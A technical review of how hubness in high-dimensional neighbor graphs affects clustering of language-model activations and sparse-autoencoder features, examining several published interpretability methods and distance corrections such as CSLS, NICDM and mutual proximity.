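A high modularity score is also an unreliable sign that the groups are right. *Enhancing Graph Topology and Clustering Quality* (2023) found that modularity and clustering accuracy rose together on Pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits. But Pendigits has only 16 measurements per digit, and Radovanović and colleagues found a skewness of only 0.44, so it has hardly any hubs. *Bad Communities with High Modularity* (2012) constructs families of graphs in which intuitively bad groupings have high modularity, even when the graph is connected. The score can also fall while the best grouping stays the same, as it does in the table at γ = 1.

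### Evidence from data with known groups

The closest test of Leiden on data with hubs comes from biology. In *Hubness reduction improves clustering and trajectory inference in single-cell transcriptomic data*, Amblard, Bac and colleagues (2021) studied datasets in which each point is a cell, described by the activity of thousands of genes. They ran Leiden on neighbor graphs with and without corrections for hubness and compared the resulting groups with known labels, such as cell lines or time points.

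Leiden generally recovered the labels less well in datasets with an estimated intrinsic dimension above 25, which also had stronger hubs under Euclidean distance. Correcting for hubness helped most in these datasets and had no clear benefit in the others. This suggests that hubs partly caused the worse results, although the correction also changes things other than hubs. However, Amblard and colleagues found no direct correlation between skewness and clustering accuracy.

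They also adjusted the resolution for each graph until Leiden produced as close as possible to the correct number of groups, a number that an investigator looking for unknown features wouldn't know. The experiment therefore tested whether cells ended up in the right groups, but not whether hubs cause groups to merge at a fixed resolution.

When Amblard and colleagues deleted the hubs and rebuilt the graph, new hubs appeared. Every list still has *k* places, so another point, often the next most central one, fills each place a deleted hub leaves. The hubs also depended on the sample. In random samples of 90% of the cells, usually less than a quarter of the hubs were the same. That is surprising if hubs are simply the points nearest a center, since losing a tenth of the data should hardly move the center. Likewise, the points that join two groups in one sample of activations may not do so in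 the next.

Across their 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues counted each entry in a neighbor list as bad if the neighbor's label differed from that of the point that listed it. The share of bad entries had almost no correlation with skewness (−0.08). It depended much more on whether nearby points had the same label, and had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of pairs within a k-means cluster whose labels differ.

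So stronger hubs change where a dataset's wrong neighbors are, but not necessarily how many there are. In datasets with a higher intrinsic dimension, a point's number of bad appearances tended to follow its total number of appearances more closely, with a correlation of 0.39 across the datasets. Bad links concentrated on a few hubs can connect many groups to the same points, while the same number spread over thousands of points may have little effect on a graph. The error count also depends on the labels, since two newsgroup posts with different labels may be similar in some other way, and two activations may share a feature that nobody has labeled.

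### k-means and hubs as cluster prototypes

K-means does not use neighbor lists, so a hub gains no extra influence by appearing in many of them. The algorithm repeatedly moves each center to the mean of the points assigned to it, and a hub counts once in that mean, like any other point.

Hubs can still be hard to place. Radovanović and colleagues measured this with the silhouette coefficient,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

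where *a* is a point's average distance to its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the closest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the point clearly belongs where it is. They took as hubs all points with a k-occurrence more than two standard deviations above the mean, and compared them with equal numbers of antihubs and of randomly chosen other points. They used spectral clustering, which groups points through a matrix of their similarities, and got similar results with k-means. On the high-dimensional datasets they selected, both hubs and antihubs had lower silhouettes than the random points. Antihubs were too far from their own cluster, and hubs were too close to other clusters.

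Being near the center of a cluster does not explain this result. For two standard normal clusters in 100 dimensions with centers 10 apart, a typical point has a silhouette of about 0.18. A point whose squared distance from its own center is two standard deviations below average has a silhouette of about 0.21, because moving inward reduces *a* by a larger proportion than *b*. The hubs in the real datasets must therefore have been unusually close to other clusters too, perhaps because they lay partly between clusters.

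Hubs that are central within one cluster can be useful. *The Role of Hubness in Clustering High-Dimensional Data* (Tomašev, Radovanović and colleagues, 2011) proposes algorithms that use hubs as cluster prototypes instead of means, or to guide the search for good centers. These algorithms performed well in several settings, particularly on very noisy data. Noise points that enter a cluster shift its mean but do not move a popular point. Choosing prototypes partly at random, while favoring popular points, can also keep the algorithm from settling too early on a poor grouping. The methods suit roughly spherical clusters and would need changes for other shapes.

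Radovanović and colleagues found a similar benefit when they had labels for only 1% to 10% of the points and used a graph to infer the rest. When few points were labeled, choosing hubs as the labeled points generally gave better accuracy than choosing points at random, and choosing antihubs gave much worse accuracy.

Both results rest on the assumption that a hub represents the points around it, which would probably be false for the garbled sentences among the top hubs in OPT and Mistral. An investigator who labels a cluster by reading its most central texts is likely to read hubs, so a few odd texts could determine the label for hundreds of others.

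### Density-based clustering and outliers

Density-based methods find crowded regions separated by emptier space. DBSCAN, a common example, labels a point as core if at least a set number of points lie within a fixed radius of it. It puts core points within that radius of each other in the same cluster, adds other points that are within the radius of a core point, and treats the rest as noise. Central points have the same advantage here as in the fixed-radius graphs described earlier.

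In the random normal example, suppose points have an average of ten neighbors within the radius, and a core point needs at least ten. Only about a fifth of the points, those closest to the mean, have an expected count of ten or more. Clustering would therefore produce a central group surrounded by stragglers and noise, although the data contain no groups. In data that do have groups, central points between two groups could link them into one cluster.

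Density methods can also discard the rare group directly. Maier and colleagues deal with noise by deleting points with low estimated density and then dropping any connected piece that contains less than a set fraction of the data. This removes chance clusters, but it could also remove a group of 12 activations out of 10,000.

Outlier detection has the opposite problem, since antihubs look unusual even when they aren't. A common outlier score is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbor. For the random normal points in 1,000 dimensions, the distance to the tenth neighbor is about 42.0 for a typical point, 43.0 for a point whose squared length is two standard deviations above average, and 40.9 for one two standard deviations below. The longer point appears in practically no neighbor lists and the shorter one in about 89, even though every coordinate of both is random noise. In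 simulations with 10,000 uniformly distributed points, Radovanović and colleagues found that the gap between the highest and lowest scores widened as the dimension rose to 100.

A search for unusual activations as possible signs of rare behavior could therefore find antihubs first, only because their distance from the center gives them high scores. Activations that do come from rare behavior would rank below many ordinary ones if they are not far from the center.

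### Hubs as shortcuts in search

The links that distort clusters can also speed up the search for neighbors. Comparing a query with every vector in a large collection is slow, so many search systems follow a graph from one vector to another that is closer to the query until they reach its neighborhood. HNSW, a widely used method, adds upper layers with fewer points so that a search can cover long distances before it moves down to the denser layers.

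Munyampirwa and colleagues removed these upper layers and compared search times on 13 datasets with 1 million to 100 million vectors. At the same accuracy, the flat graph was about as fast as the layered one, both for typical queries and for the slowest 1%. On two large datasets, building the flat graph used 38% to 39% less peak memory.

Munyampirwa and colleagues propose that hubs serve the same purpose as the missing layers. They tracked each search's path on four datasets and found that the share of hubs was highest in the first 5% to 10% of steps. Hubs also tended to link to other hubs, which would give a search a connected route across the data. But here a hub means a point that searches visit especially often, and HNSW selects its links by more than closeness. The evidence is also correlational, because they did not remove the hubs to see whether searches slowed down.

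Neighbor graphs of random points have a similar structure. Radovanović and colleagues counted how many of the shortest paths between other points pass through each point. For uniformly distributed data, the correlation between this count and *N*₅ rose from 0.31 in 3 dimensions to 0.54 in 20 and 0.65 in 100. A search can pass through a hub that doesn't resemble the query, because it finishes by comparing actual distances to the query. A clustering algorithm treats the same links as evidence that the points belong together and doesn't make this final comparison.

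An investigator can therefore use hubs to find neighbors quickly and still reduce the hubs' influence before clustering. But fast search returns approximate neighbor lists. Radovanović and colleagues left open how well such lists preserve the true k-occurrences, so a hub count from them may partly reflect the search method.

### How a bad group affects the search for features

The statistical test that compares SAE features inside and outside a group does not check whether the group itself is correct. If hubs have merged a rare group into a larger one, the test will mostly return features of the larger group.

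Suppose a feature fires on 10 of the 12 unusual activations and on 1% of all others. If the algorithm isolates the 12, the feature fires on 83% of the group and stands out. If it groups them with 500 other activations, the feature fires on about 15 of the 512, or 2.9%. With enough data the test might still detect the difference from 1%, but a feature for dialogue that fires on 90% of the group and 20% of the rest would rank far above it. The investigator would correctly label the group as dialogue and overlook the first feature.

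If an investigator tests a spurious group on the same activations used to form it, the test can appear to confirm something that isn't there. In the random normal example, a hub two standard deviations closer to the mean in squared length appears in about 89 neighbor lists. These 89 points have the hub in their lists because they happen to lie unusually far in its direction, averaging 2.7 standard deviations above the rest of the data along it. A standard test that treated them as a group chosen in advance would find a difference of about 25 standard errors, even though all the coordinates are random.

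An SAE feature whose direction is close to the hub's would tend to fire more in such a group, so its label would describe the hub better than it describes the members. Testing many features makes it more likely that one fits, but correcting for the number of tests would not remove a difference this large.

Holding out half of the activations does not solve the problem if the investigator assigns them to groups by the same distances. New points near the hub will also lie far in its direction, so the result will replicate. To avoid this, the investigator has to choose new texts by whether the label describes them, before looking at their activations.

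## What have published methods for clustering activations found, and how exposed are they?

Researchers have used clustering to group prompts by language, to find directions that track a concept, and to recover many of the patterns that sparse autoencoders learn. None of the papers appears to report k-occurrences, so we have to infer each method's exposure to hubs from its steps. Methods that build a nearest-neighbor graph are the most exposed. Methods that assign activations to centers are less exposed because they don't use neighbor lists, but a center near the middle of the data can still be assigned too many points.

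### A neighbor graph of prompts

The closest published match to the pipeline in the first section is FeatureFinder, the part of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent system that searches for features. It preprocesses each prompt's SAE feature strengths as that section describes, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbors, and clusters the prompts using Leiden at a resolution of 0.5. It then tests which SAE features fire more strongly in one cluster than in the rest, and keeps those with a large and statistically significant difference.

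Two preprocessing steps lower the exposure to hubs. Taking logarithms keeps a few very strong features from dominating the distances. FeatureFinder also builds the graph from at most 50 of its principal components, which limits the dimension of the data. Fifty dimensions are still enough for hubs to form, since random normal data had a skewness of about 2 in only 20 dimensions. No later step limits how many links a central prompt can receive.

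Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested the graph on 10,000 prompts, 500 in each of 20 languages, using SAE features from layer 0 of a Gemma 2 model. They compared the groups with the true languages using the adjusted Rand index,

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}$$

Here *S* is the number of pairs of prompts that share both a group and a language. *E* is the expected value of *S* if the prompts were shuffled among groups of the same sizes. *M* is the average of the number of pairs that share a group and the number that share a language. The index is 1 when the groups match the languages perfectly and about 0 when the groups are random.

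| Method | Adjusted Rand index | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| kNN graph with Leiden | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| k-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Random groups | 0.000 | −0.042 |

The graph did much better than the other methods, so any harm from hubs was too small to cancel its advantage. Part of that advantage may come from preprocessing, because it is unclear whether the other methods also used the logarithms and principal components. The score is still modest, even though the task was easy because Thai, Korean, Hebrew and Hindi each have a script that no other language in the set uses, and layer 0 is close to the raw tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about abstract features in middle layers.

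The silhouette scores rank the three methods in the opposite order. An investigator without labels who chose the method with the most compact and best separated groups would have chosen k-means, the worst of the three. Relying on geometric quality scores alone could lead to the same error in other searches.

It is also unclear how much the graph affects the features that FeatureFinder returns. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say in one place that the tests compare Leiden's groups, but their formula compares prompts by the labels that came with them. If the tests use those labels, hubs in the graph cannot affect the results. For five language families, the tests produced 8,353 candidate features, and a language model then filtered these for relevance, leaving 69.

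The same steps, applied to the individual neurons of a small model trained on Python code, found two of four neurons that earlier researchers had identified by hand. The steps missed one neuron that responded to both categories being compared and another that operates on a quantity FeatureFinder did not measure.

### Why did 3,400 prompts form 271 communities?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried 18 combinations of settings on a smaller set of 200 prompts in each of 17 languages. The adjusted Rand index fell to between 0.016 and 0.031, and Leiden returned between 185 and 396 communities. With the default settings, it split the 3,400 prompts into 271 communities averaging 12.5 prompts each, fewer than the 15 neighbors of a single prompt.

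The prompts fragmented into 271 communities, whereas hubs should join groups. That count is also hard to explain for an ordinary kNN graph. If the graph keeps every link, each separate piece contains at least 16 prompts (one prompt and its 15 neighbors), so the 3,400 prompts can form at most 212 pieces. Leiden would have had to separate some linked prompts to reach 271 communities. But by the merging rule in the previous section, a single link between two communities of average size should be enough to merge them at this resolution.

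Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the low scores to the smaller dataset. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a list of 15 neighbors covers a larger share of a smaller dataset, which would normally produce fewer communities. They don't give the number of communities for the larger dataset, but it can be estimated from two scores they report: a homogeneity of 0.548 (how far each community keeps to one language) and a completeness of 0.525 (how far each language stays in one community). The ratio of these scores implies that the communities were about as varied as 23 groups of equal size. It would be odd if removing two-thirds of the prompts raised the number from about 23 to 271.

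The 271 communities must also differ greatly in size. Their normalized mutual information with the languages, which measures how much knowing a prompt's community helps predict its language, was 0.167. If all the communities had 12 or 13 prompts, an adjusted Rand index of 0.024 would require normalized mutual information above 0.23. So there are probably a few large communities and many tiny ones, and the large ones may well mix languages.

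Several causes would fit these numbers:

- The prompts may include many near-copies, which would form small, tight clumps. The average silhouette was 0.350 in this run, compared with 0.005 on the larger set, so the groups were much more compact.
- The software may have dropped some links. If it kept only mutual links, every antihub would become a community of its own. Hubness would then be the cause after all.
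- Leiden may have optimized a score other than modularity. Some alternatives favor small, dense groups.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do not report the sizes of the communities or the k-occurrences of the prompts, which would help to decide between these explanations. They also do not describe how they combined the neighbor lists into a graph.

They conclude that the method is robust because the normalized mutual information varied little, from 0.151 to 0.175. This is weak support because the measure isn't corrected for chance and tends to rise with the number of groups, even when the groups are random. The comparison of 50 principal components with 200 was also narrower than it looks if the graph followed the default rule, since it would have used 45 components in one case and 50 in the other.

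### Regions around fixed activations

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) groups activations without a neighbor graph. The method reads a stream of activations once. An activation within a set distance of an existing exemplar joins the region of the nearest one, and any other activation becomes a new exemplar, which never moves. The process stops when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, creates no new region.

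Rumbelow subtracts an estimate of the activations' shared offset and scales each activation to length one, then measures distance as one minus cosine similarity. The threshold is a percentile *p* of the distances between randomly paired activations, so *p* = 1 means that 1% of pairs are closer than the threshold. A smaller *p* gives more and smaller regions. Building one set of regions took 3.6 million activations, about 1,100 times fewer than were used to train a comparable sparse autoencoder.

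Several of these choices reduce exposure to hubs. Cosine distance on centered data removes the advantage that short vectors have under Euclidean distance. Rumbelow also leaves out the special token that begins each text, which often has a massive activation. And a threshold lets an isolated activation start its own group instead of forcing it into an unrelated one.

The fixed exemplars are meant to avoid a problem that closely resembles hubness. Online clustering usually represents each region by the running mean of its members. When Rumbelow tried this, it often produced regions that took in most of the stream as their means moved toward the mean of the whole dataset.

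The random normal data from earlier sections show why this can happen. In 1,000 dimensions, even a point's ten nearest neighbors are about 42 away, but the mean of ten random points is only about 33 from a typical new point, because averaging cancels most of their individual differences. A new activation therefore tends to be closer to the mean of a region with a few members than to a region with only one. As the larger region gains members, its mean moves closer to the center of the data, and it attracts still more activations.

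Under cosine distance, the length of the mean has no effect, so this process can occur only if the activations still share some direction after centering. Rumbelow gives no figures for the huge regions, so it is hard to tell how strong that direction was. Ordinary k-means is less prone to the problem because all of its centers are averages of many points from early on, so none competes against single activations.

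Fixed exemplars stop the runaway growth, but an exemplar near the middle of the data still has more activations within its threshold. The published region sizes suggest that this could matter. At *p* = 1, an average activation has 1% of the others within the threshold, so 100 regions of that size could cover the data if they did not overlap. But for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the method created 20,295 regions, with an average of about 740 of the 15 million activations (0.005%) in each.

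This gap has two possible explanations, both involving hubs. The regions around the exemplars may overlap heavily, as they can in high-dimensional spaces. An activation within range of several exemplars then joins the nearest one, which favors central exemplars. Alternatively, the number of close neighbors may vary greatly between activations, which is the form hubness takes in a fixed-radius graph.

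Rumbelow's software already stores each region's member count, which could help to settle this. The count is nearly a k-occurrence with *k* = 1, since it is the number of activations for which that region's exemplar was the nearest. The match is inexact because exemplars that appear early have longer to collect members. Rumbelow does not report how unequal the counts are, but has released most of the regions built for these tests. Computing the skewness of their member counts may be the easiest way to get a first measurement of something like hubness in middle-layer activations.

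### What the exemplar results measure

Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, and half of each set contains the concept. For every concept, Rumbelow used the training texts to choose the one region that best separated the two halves, then measured how well it separated the test texts. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

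The best set of regions scored 0.937 on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The best sparse autoencoder method, which chose one feature per concept in the same way, scored 0.911. Simple supervised methods that fit a new direction for each concept scored 0.946.

These results show that the regions contain useful directions, but they don't test the groups, because the scores don't depend on which tokens the method assigned to each region. Rumbelow scores a text by the highest cosine between any of its tokens and a direction that represents the region. This score also gives little information about hubs, because a representative that is close to everything would fail to separate the training texts and would not be chosen. A supervised classifier based only on which words a text contains scored 0.931, so many of these concepts are easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

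Rumbelow compared two ways to represent a region, the mean of its members and its original exemplar.

| Percentile *p* | Regions | Score with region means | Score with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The mean did better every time, by as much as 0.105. Averaging a region's members cancels the features they don't share. This makes running means dangerous while the regions are forming, but makes means good descriptions of the regions afterward. But the gap varies irregularly, and the scores for each *p* come from a single build, so small differences between rows may not be reliable.

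The order of the stream affects which activations become exemplars, so another order gives different regions. Rumbelow proposes a statistic that predicts from a single build which regions will reappear:

$$D = \log_{10}\left(|C|\,c^2\right)$$

Here |*C*| is the number of members, and *c* is the length of the average of their unit vectors. If all members point the same way, *c* is 1 and *D* is the logarithm of |*C*|. If they point in unrelated directions, *c*² is about 1/|*C*| and *D* is about 0.

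To test it, Rumbelow built the regions for layer 12 with five different orders, matched the regions of each pair of builds, and computed the cosine between the matched means. The rank correlation between *D* and this cosine was about 0.68 at all three resolutions. The 20% of regions with the highest *D* had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the 20% with the lowest. Most of the predictive power comes from region size, since the logarithm of the member count alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with the cosine.

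*D* can help an investigator set aside unreliable regions, but it cannot identify nuisance hubs. A region near the middle of the data could have many members and reappear in every build, because changing the order of the activations does not move the middle. It would then have a high *D* even if its members had nothing in common except being near the middle. A region for a rare feature would tend to have a low *D* because it is small, so an investigator who kept only the regions with the highest *D* could discard it.

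Rumbelow also shows how common content can hide a weaker feature. The test used last-token activations from 300 short prompts, each containing a number, a color in parentheses and a final color. At a coarse resolution, the method found three regions, one for each final color. At a finer resolution, it separated the prompts by their pair of colors almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.99. But it never produced a region for the color in parentheses alone, even when one color appeared only in parentheses. In that case, it split the other regions according to that color.

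This is a small, artificial example of the dominant groups described in the first section, measured in a real model's middle layer. The final color has more weight in the distance, which is enough to explain the result without hubs. Rumbelow expects a feature that is always weaker than its neighbors to separate only after everything stronger has, and by then there may be too many regions to read. This limit could matter more than hubs in a search for rare features.

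Rumbelow has not yet compared cosine with other distances, or centered data with uncentered data, so it is unknown how much these choices contribute to the results.

### Repeated k-means

A simpler method also gives readable groups. A 2026 experiment collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out the first token of each text. After centering the activations and scaling them to length one, it used k-means to divide a sample of one million into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048.

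A language model then judged whether the clusters were coherent. In each trial it was given 20 snippets of text from one cluster and 20 from 20 different clusters, and had to pick the set that came from a single cluster. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer.

The comparison is uneven, as the experimenter acknowledges. The judge saw the 20 best snippets for each cluster or feature. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so those 20 were the top 0.01%. Each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features had only about 39 candidates, so the 20 were roughly the top half and included many weak examples.

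The 97% figure also may not measure the quality of whole clusters. The best examples were those closest to the cluster's center, and hubs tend to be among them, so the judge may never have seen the members that fit badly. Many clusters also follow the token itself or its grammatical role, such as one that contains the word "in" after a verb. Twenty snippets that all highlight the same word are easy to tell from twenty that highlight different ones, so a method that only grouped identical tokens would also do well on this test.

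A second experiment tested whether the model uses the information that the clusters represent. After a prompt that ended in "import java", the experimenter replaced the last token's activation with one pointing toward the center of a cluster for "org" in Java code. The model then continued as if the prompt had ended in "org". This shows that a cluster's center can be a meaningful direction, although the published evidence consists of two examples.

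This method is among the least exposed to hubs in this section because it uses no neighbor lists and drops the first tokens before computing the mean. The remaining risk is that it assigns activations that lie between clusters to an arbitrary cluster.

### Graphs of features

Researchers also cluster the features of sparse autoencoders. Features that fire very often are the most likely hubs, since they occur alongside almost all the others. Whether they become hubs depends on how the researcher scores similarity between features.

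The graph in *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses the scaled mutual information mentioned in the first section, which is mutual information divided by the geometric mean of the two features' entropies. A feature's entropy measures how uncertain it is whether the feature will fire. The table shows why the division matters, using a common feature that fires on half of all samples and a rare one that fires on 0.1%.

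| Pair of features | Mutual information | After dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Two common features that fire together on 28% of samples, where chance predicts 25% | 0.0072 | 0.010 |
| A rare feature that fires only when a common one does | 0.0007 | 0.009 |
| Two rare features that overlap half of the time | 0.0029 | 0.37 |
| Two rare features that always fire together | 0.0079 | 1.00 |

Without the division, two common features with a slight association would score almost as high as two rare features that always fire together, and common features would fill the graph with links to one another. With the division, the rare pair scores about 100 times as high as the common pair. A common feature also scores very low with a rare feature, even if the rare one never fires without it. This scoring therefore protects well against hubs that arise from frequency alone.

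The protection is incomplete because the graph keeps the top 1% of pairs, whatever their scores. With about 65,000 features, that is about 21 million links, or an average of about 650 per feature. Most pairs of features are probably almost independent, so the cutoff score could be low enough to include many links to common features. *Anatomy of Post-Training* does not appear to report the cutoff or how the links are distributed. Long texts could add to the problem by giving every feature more chances to fire, which makes unrelated features appear associated.

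Very rare features can also be linked by chance. If two features each fire on 10 of 100,000 samples and happen to fire together once, their score would be about 0.06, several times higher than the score of a rare feature paired with the common feature that always accompanies it. Requiring a minimum number of joint firings would remove such links.

The researchers predicted which of the 814 groups of features that Leiden found in this graph would become more or less active after a model trained on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Across the groups, the predictions explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes. This doesn't prove that the groups are natural, because if single features are predictable, averages over almost any groups of them will be too.

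An earlier study, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), used Leiden and a similar algorithm to group features across layers. The simple communities were often long chains with one feature per layer that all fired on many of the same tokens. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so such a chain may be only one feature counted several times. Other communities were more informative, such as one in which a feature for the word "evidence" in several contexts led to a feature for evidence in court in a later layer. In the example communities, features from the same layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The clustering had not used those similarities, so they are partly independent support for the groups.

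Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, clustered 2,048 features from GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they drew a graph linking the tokens that occur together near its strongest activations. They then measured how similar the graphs were, reduced the results to two dimensions, and ran k-means with ten clusters. Hubs can hardly affect k-means in two dimensions.

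Instead, common content dominates the result, and nine of the ten clusters consisted mainly of punctuation and other symbols. The clusters' purity, the share of features that match the main type of their cluster, was 0.760. A simpler method that compared only how often each token appeared scored 0.854. The 0.760 is also barely better than putting every feature in a single cluster, which would have scored about 0.754 because about 75% of the features were of the symbol type.

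Frequent features may contribute to this. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues kept features that fired on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens. The tokens around a feature that fires almost everywhere are the most common tokens in the text, whatever the feature represents, so such features will look alike. Changing the limits barely affected the purity, but the purity was already close to what it would be without clustering, so it could not have fallen much further.

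### Graphs of susceptibilities

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered vectors of susceptibilities rather than activations. A token's susceptibilities are estimates of how each attention head in a model would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in the same context. Tokens should have similar susceptibilities if the model predicts them for similar reasons.

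One published study computed 780,000 vectors for Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and linked two vectors if either was among the other's 45 nearest neighbors. This rule doesn't limit how many links a hub can have, but three other steps in the method reduce the influence of central points.

First, they subtracted the average of each vector's coordinates from every coordinate in that vector. This removes a response that nearly all tokens share and would otherwise dominate the distances.

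Second, they gave each link the weight

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}\right)$$

where σ is the distance from a point to its 45th neighbor. A hub is usually close to its own neighbors, so its σ is small and its links are weaker. In high-dimensional data, however, this effect can be tiny. In the random normal example with 1,000 dimensions, if σ were the distance to the tenth neighbor, a link of length 42 to a strong hub would weigh only about 3% less than the same link to a typical point. Susceptibilities have far fewer coordinates, one per attention head, so the weights may do more there.

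Third, they allowed points to remain ungrouped. Their algorithm starts from a random point, ranks the points around it by how often a random walk from that point visits them, and looks for a set with few links to the outside. In the dense middle of the data it usually finds no such set, so it rejects the attempt and rules those points out as later starting points. This avoids inventing groups where hubs are most likely. But the algorithm would miss a rare pattern whose points lie in the dense middle, and it ignores any group with fewer than 20 points.

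The result was 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as an opening parenthesis in a function call and one in a multiple-choice list. Others group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues read 30 random clusters and found that in most, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the examples. About half of the 510 clusters matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on a larger Pythia model.

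They also checked the Pythia-14M clusters without reading them, by measuring how well separated the same groups of tokens were in graphs built from larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters remained clearly better separated than random sets of tokens. Groups that came only from accidents of one model's geometry would probably fail this test, but groups based on common surface patterns would pass.

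When Gordon and colleagues ran the clustering from scratch on the larger models, it found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest this is because susceptibilities are harder to estimate in larger models, distances are noisier with more coordinates, and larger models respond to more patterns at once. Stronger hubs would be one form of noisier distances, since links to hubs make real groups look less separate. Comparing the k-occurrences in the small and large models' graphs would show whether hubs became stronger as the number of clusters fell.

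## Which corrections reduce hubness, and what do they cost?

An investigator who finds hubs in a set of activations can correct the distances between the vectors without changing the vectors themselves. Most corrections compare the distance between two points with each point's usual distances to its own neighbors, so a point that is close to everything no longer counts as especially close to anything. Several of these methods greatly reduce hubness in images, texts and biological data, and they often improve the neighbor lists too. But the reduction in hubness is only loosely related to the improvement in neighbor lists, and no published work appears to test any of these corrections on language-model activations.

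### Scaling by the distance to a point's neighbors

Local scaling, which Zelnik-Manor and Perona proposed in 2004 for a clustering method, replaces the distance *d*(*x*, *y*) with

$$\mathrm{LS}(x,y)=1-e^{-s},\qquad s=\frac{d(x,y)}{\sigma_x}\cdot\frac{d(x,y)}{\sigma_y}$$

where σₓ is the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbor. The result is small only if the two points are close by the standards of both. A nuisance hub tends to be close to its own neighbors as well, so its σ is small and the correction moves it away from other points.

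The non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (NICDM), which comes from image search, uses the average distance μ from a point to its *k* nearest neighbors:

$$\mathrm{NICDM}(x,y)=\frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mu_x\,\mu_y}}$$

NICDM's average distance should be less sensitive to chance than local scaling's distance to a single neighbor. Otherwise the two methods are nearly the same. If σ and μ were equal, local scaling would be 1 − exp(−NICDM²), which puts neighbors in the same order as NICDM.

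Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) applies the same idea to cosine similarity. Its inventors wanted to match words between languages, where a few words came out as the translation of many others. With *r*(*x*) as the average cosine between *x* and its *k* nearest neighbors, the score is

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r(x)-r(y)$$

Suppose that a query has *r* = 0.6 and two candidate neighbors.

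| Candidate | Cosine with the query | *r* of the candidate | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.40 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.0 |
| Ordinary point | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.30 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

Cosine ranks the hub first, but CSLS ranks the ordinary point first. CSLS could still rank the hub first if the hub's cosine with the query were above 0.80. The query's *r* is the same in both rows, so it cannot affect the order. It matters only when an investigator compares links that start from different points, as in a graph that keeps the closest 1% of all pairs.

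### Why one round removes only half of the advantage

If a hub is closer to every other point by a uniform amount, CSLS, NICDM and local scaling remove only about half of that advantage. Suppose the hub's cosine with every other point is 0.10 higher than it would otherwise be. Its *r* is then also 0.10 higher, so its CSLS score rises by 0.20 from the doubled cosine and falls by 0.10 through *r*. In NICDM, a hub that is 4% closer to everything has a μ about 4% smaller, so dividing by the square root of μ raises its distances by only about 2%.

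The iterated version, ICDM, repeats the correction on its own output:

$$d^{(t+1)}(x,y)=d^{(t)}(x,y)\,\frac{\bar\mu^{(t)}}{\sqrt{\mu_x^{(t)}\,\mu_y^{(t)}}}$$

The average of all the μ values, written with a bar, keeps the overall scale constant. Each round removes about half of the advantage that is left. For the earlier example of 10,000 random normal points with *k* = 10, the same arithmetic as before gives these expected counts:

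| Squared length of the point | No correction | One round (NICDM) | Two rounds | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.8 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Two standard deviations low | 89 | 51 | 27 | 10 |
| Three standard deviations low | 480 | 133 | 46 | 10 |

One round gives typical points a fair number of places but leaves the strongest hubs with more than ten times the average.

Real data behave similarly. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) ran the iteration on 16 combinations of image collections and image encoders in *GICDM*, a paper on judging image generators. After one round, each point's average neighbor distance was between 0.84 and 1.51 times the overall average. After five rounds the range was 0.985 to 1.022, close to what repeated halving predicts, and after ten rounds every point was within 0.17% of the average. They also prove that equal averages mean equal estimated density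 around every point, so ICDM removes the density gradient that Hara and colleagues say causes hubs.

DisSimLocal, which Hara and colleagues proposed, aims at the gradient directly. It replaces the overall mean in their earlier correction, which failed on data with two clusters, with a local mean:

$$\mathrm{DSL}(x,y)=\lVert x-y\rVert^2-\lVert x-c_k(x)\rVert^2-\lVert y-c_k(y)\rVert^2$$

Here *c*ₖ(*x*) is the mean of the *k* nearest neighbors of *x*. If a point's squared distances to all other points are smaller by some amount, its squared distance to this local mean is smaller by nearly the same amount. In random normal data, one round of DisSimLocal therefore removes nearly all of that point's advantage.

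### Mutual proximity and inverted softmax

Mutual proximity compares ranks instead of distances. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, define it as the probability that a random third point is farther from both *x* and *y* than they are from each other. With *n* points, one can find it by counting:

$$\mathrm{MP}(x,y)=\frac{\left|\{j: d(x,j)>d(x,y)\}\cap\{j: d(y,j)>d(x,y)\}\right|}{n-2}$$

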